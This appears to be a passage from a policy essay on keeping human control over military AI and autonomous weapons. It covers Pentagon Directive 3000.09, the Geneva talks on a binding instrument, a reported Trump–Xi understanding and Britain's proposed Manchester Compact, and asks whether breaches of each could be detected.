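The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The 2023 version requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where to use a weapon, for how long and against what, so a person does not have to approve every shot. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

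The directive protects human control, and it relies on design and limits, which suits tracking fairly well. The department's own reviewers, its inspector general, Congress or a leak would reveal a breach, but a foreign government would probably not learn of it. The secretary can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, which matters more now that at least one supplier has tied its own limits to department policy.

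Most countries want a binding international rule on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favor of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). In November, the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

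Majority support made little difference at the conference in Geneva that took up the question from November 16, because the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus and any one of them can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries weakened the text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday, states had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". In the early hours of Saturday, the draft still mentioned negotiation, prohibitions and restrictions, and Russia reportedly objected to all three. The states finally decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains unsettled.

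That decision does not yet protect any standard. A later treaty would protect human control, but it would need something like Gubrud and Altmann's records for anyone to notice a breach. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, yet it led dozens of countries to destroy their stockpiles. However, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Their decision fits the competitive argument. A ban on unsupervised weapons would give them even less assurance about Russia, because breaches would be harder to see than breaches of the landmine treaty.

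### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account the next day and described the agreement in two ways (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human.

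Under the first version, a person would have to take part in choosing every target, though "involved" might mean only watching a screen. Under the second, a president could order a campaign and let software choose all 1,000 targets a day. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

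The agreement is meant to protect human control, but without a written text neither country could easily prove that the other had broken it. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. That is plausible for the decision to start a war, which leaders have strong reasons to keep for themselves, but much less so for individual strikes, where removing people may bring an advantage and the other side couldn't see the change.

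The United States and China have at least created ways to raise suspicions with each other. In September they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could be useful if a drone crossed a border by mistake, because both countries would benefit if its owner explained honestly before the other side fired back. But a state that had secretly removed its human operators would have no reason to use the channel to admit it.

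### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a more substantial agreement with a different focus. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

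The duty to step in protects control, and the duty to report protects part of answerability. Nothing on the list would let people contest a decision or hold anyone liable for harm. Unlike the agreement between Trump and Xi, the independent checks could uncover a breach without relying on a developer's honesty. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, so the guardrails may soon become more precise.

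Before a developer sells a model to an army, experts could test whether it obeys an order to stop, but they couldn't see what the army did with it afterward. The guardrails mostly apply to developers, so a military could connect a tested model to its weapons and remove the approval step without breaking any of the duties on developers. To cover that, the G20 countries would have to open their own armed forces to some kind of inspection, and two members, the United States and Russia, had just refused in Geneva even to promise negotiations.
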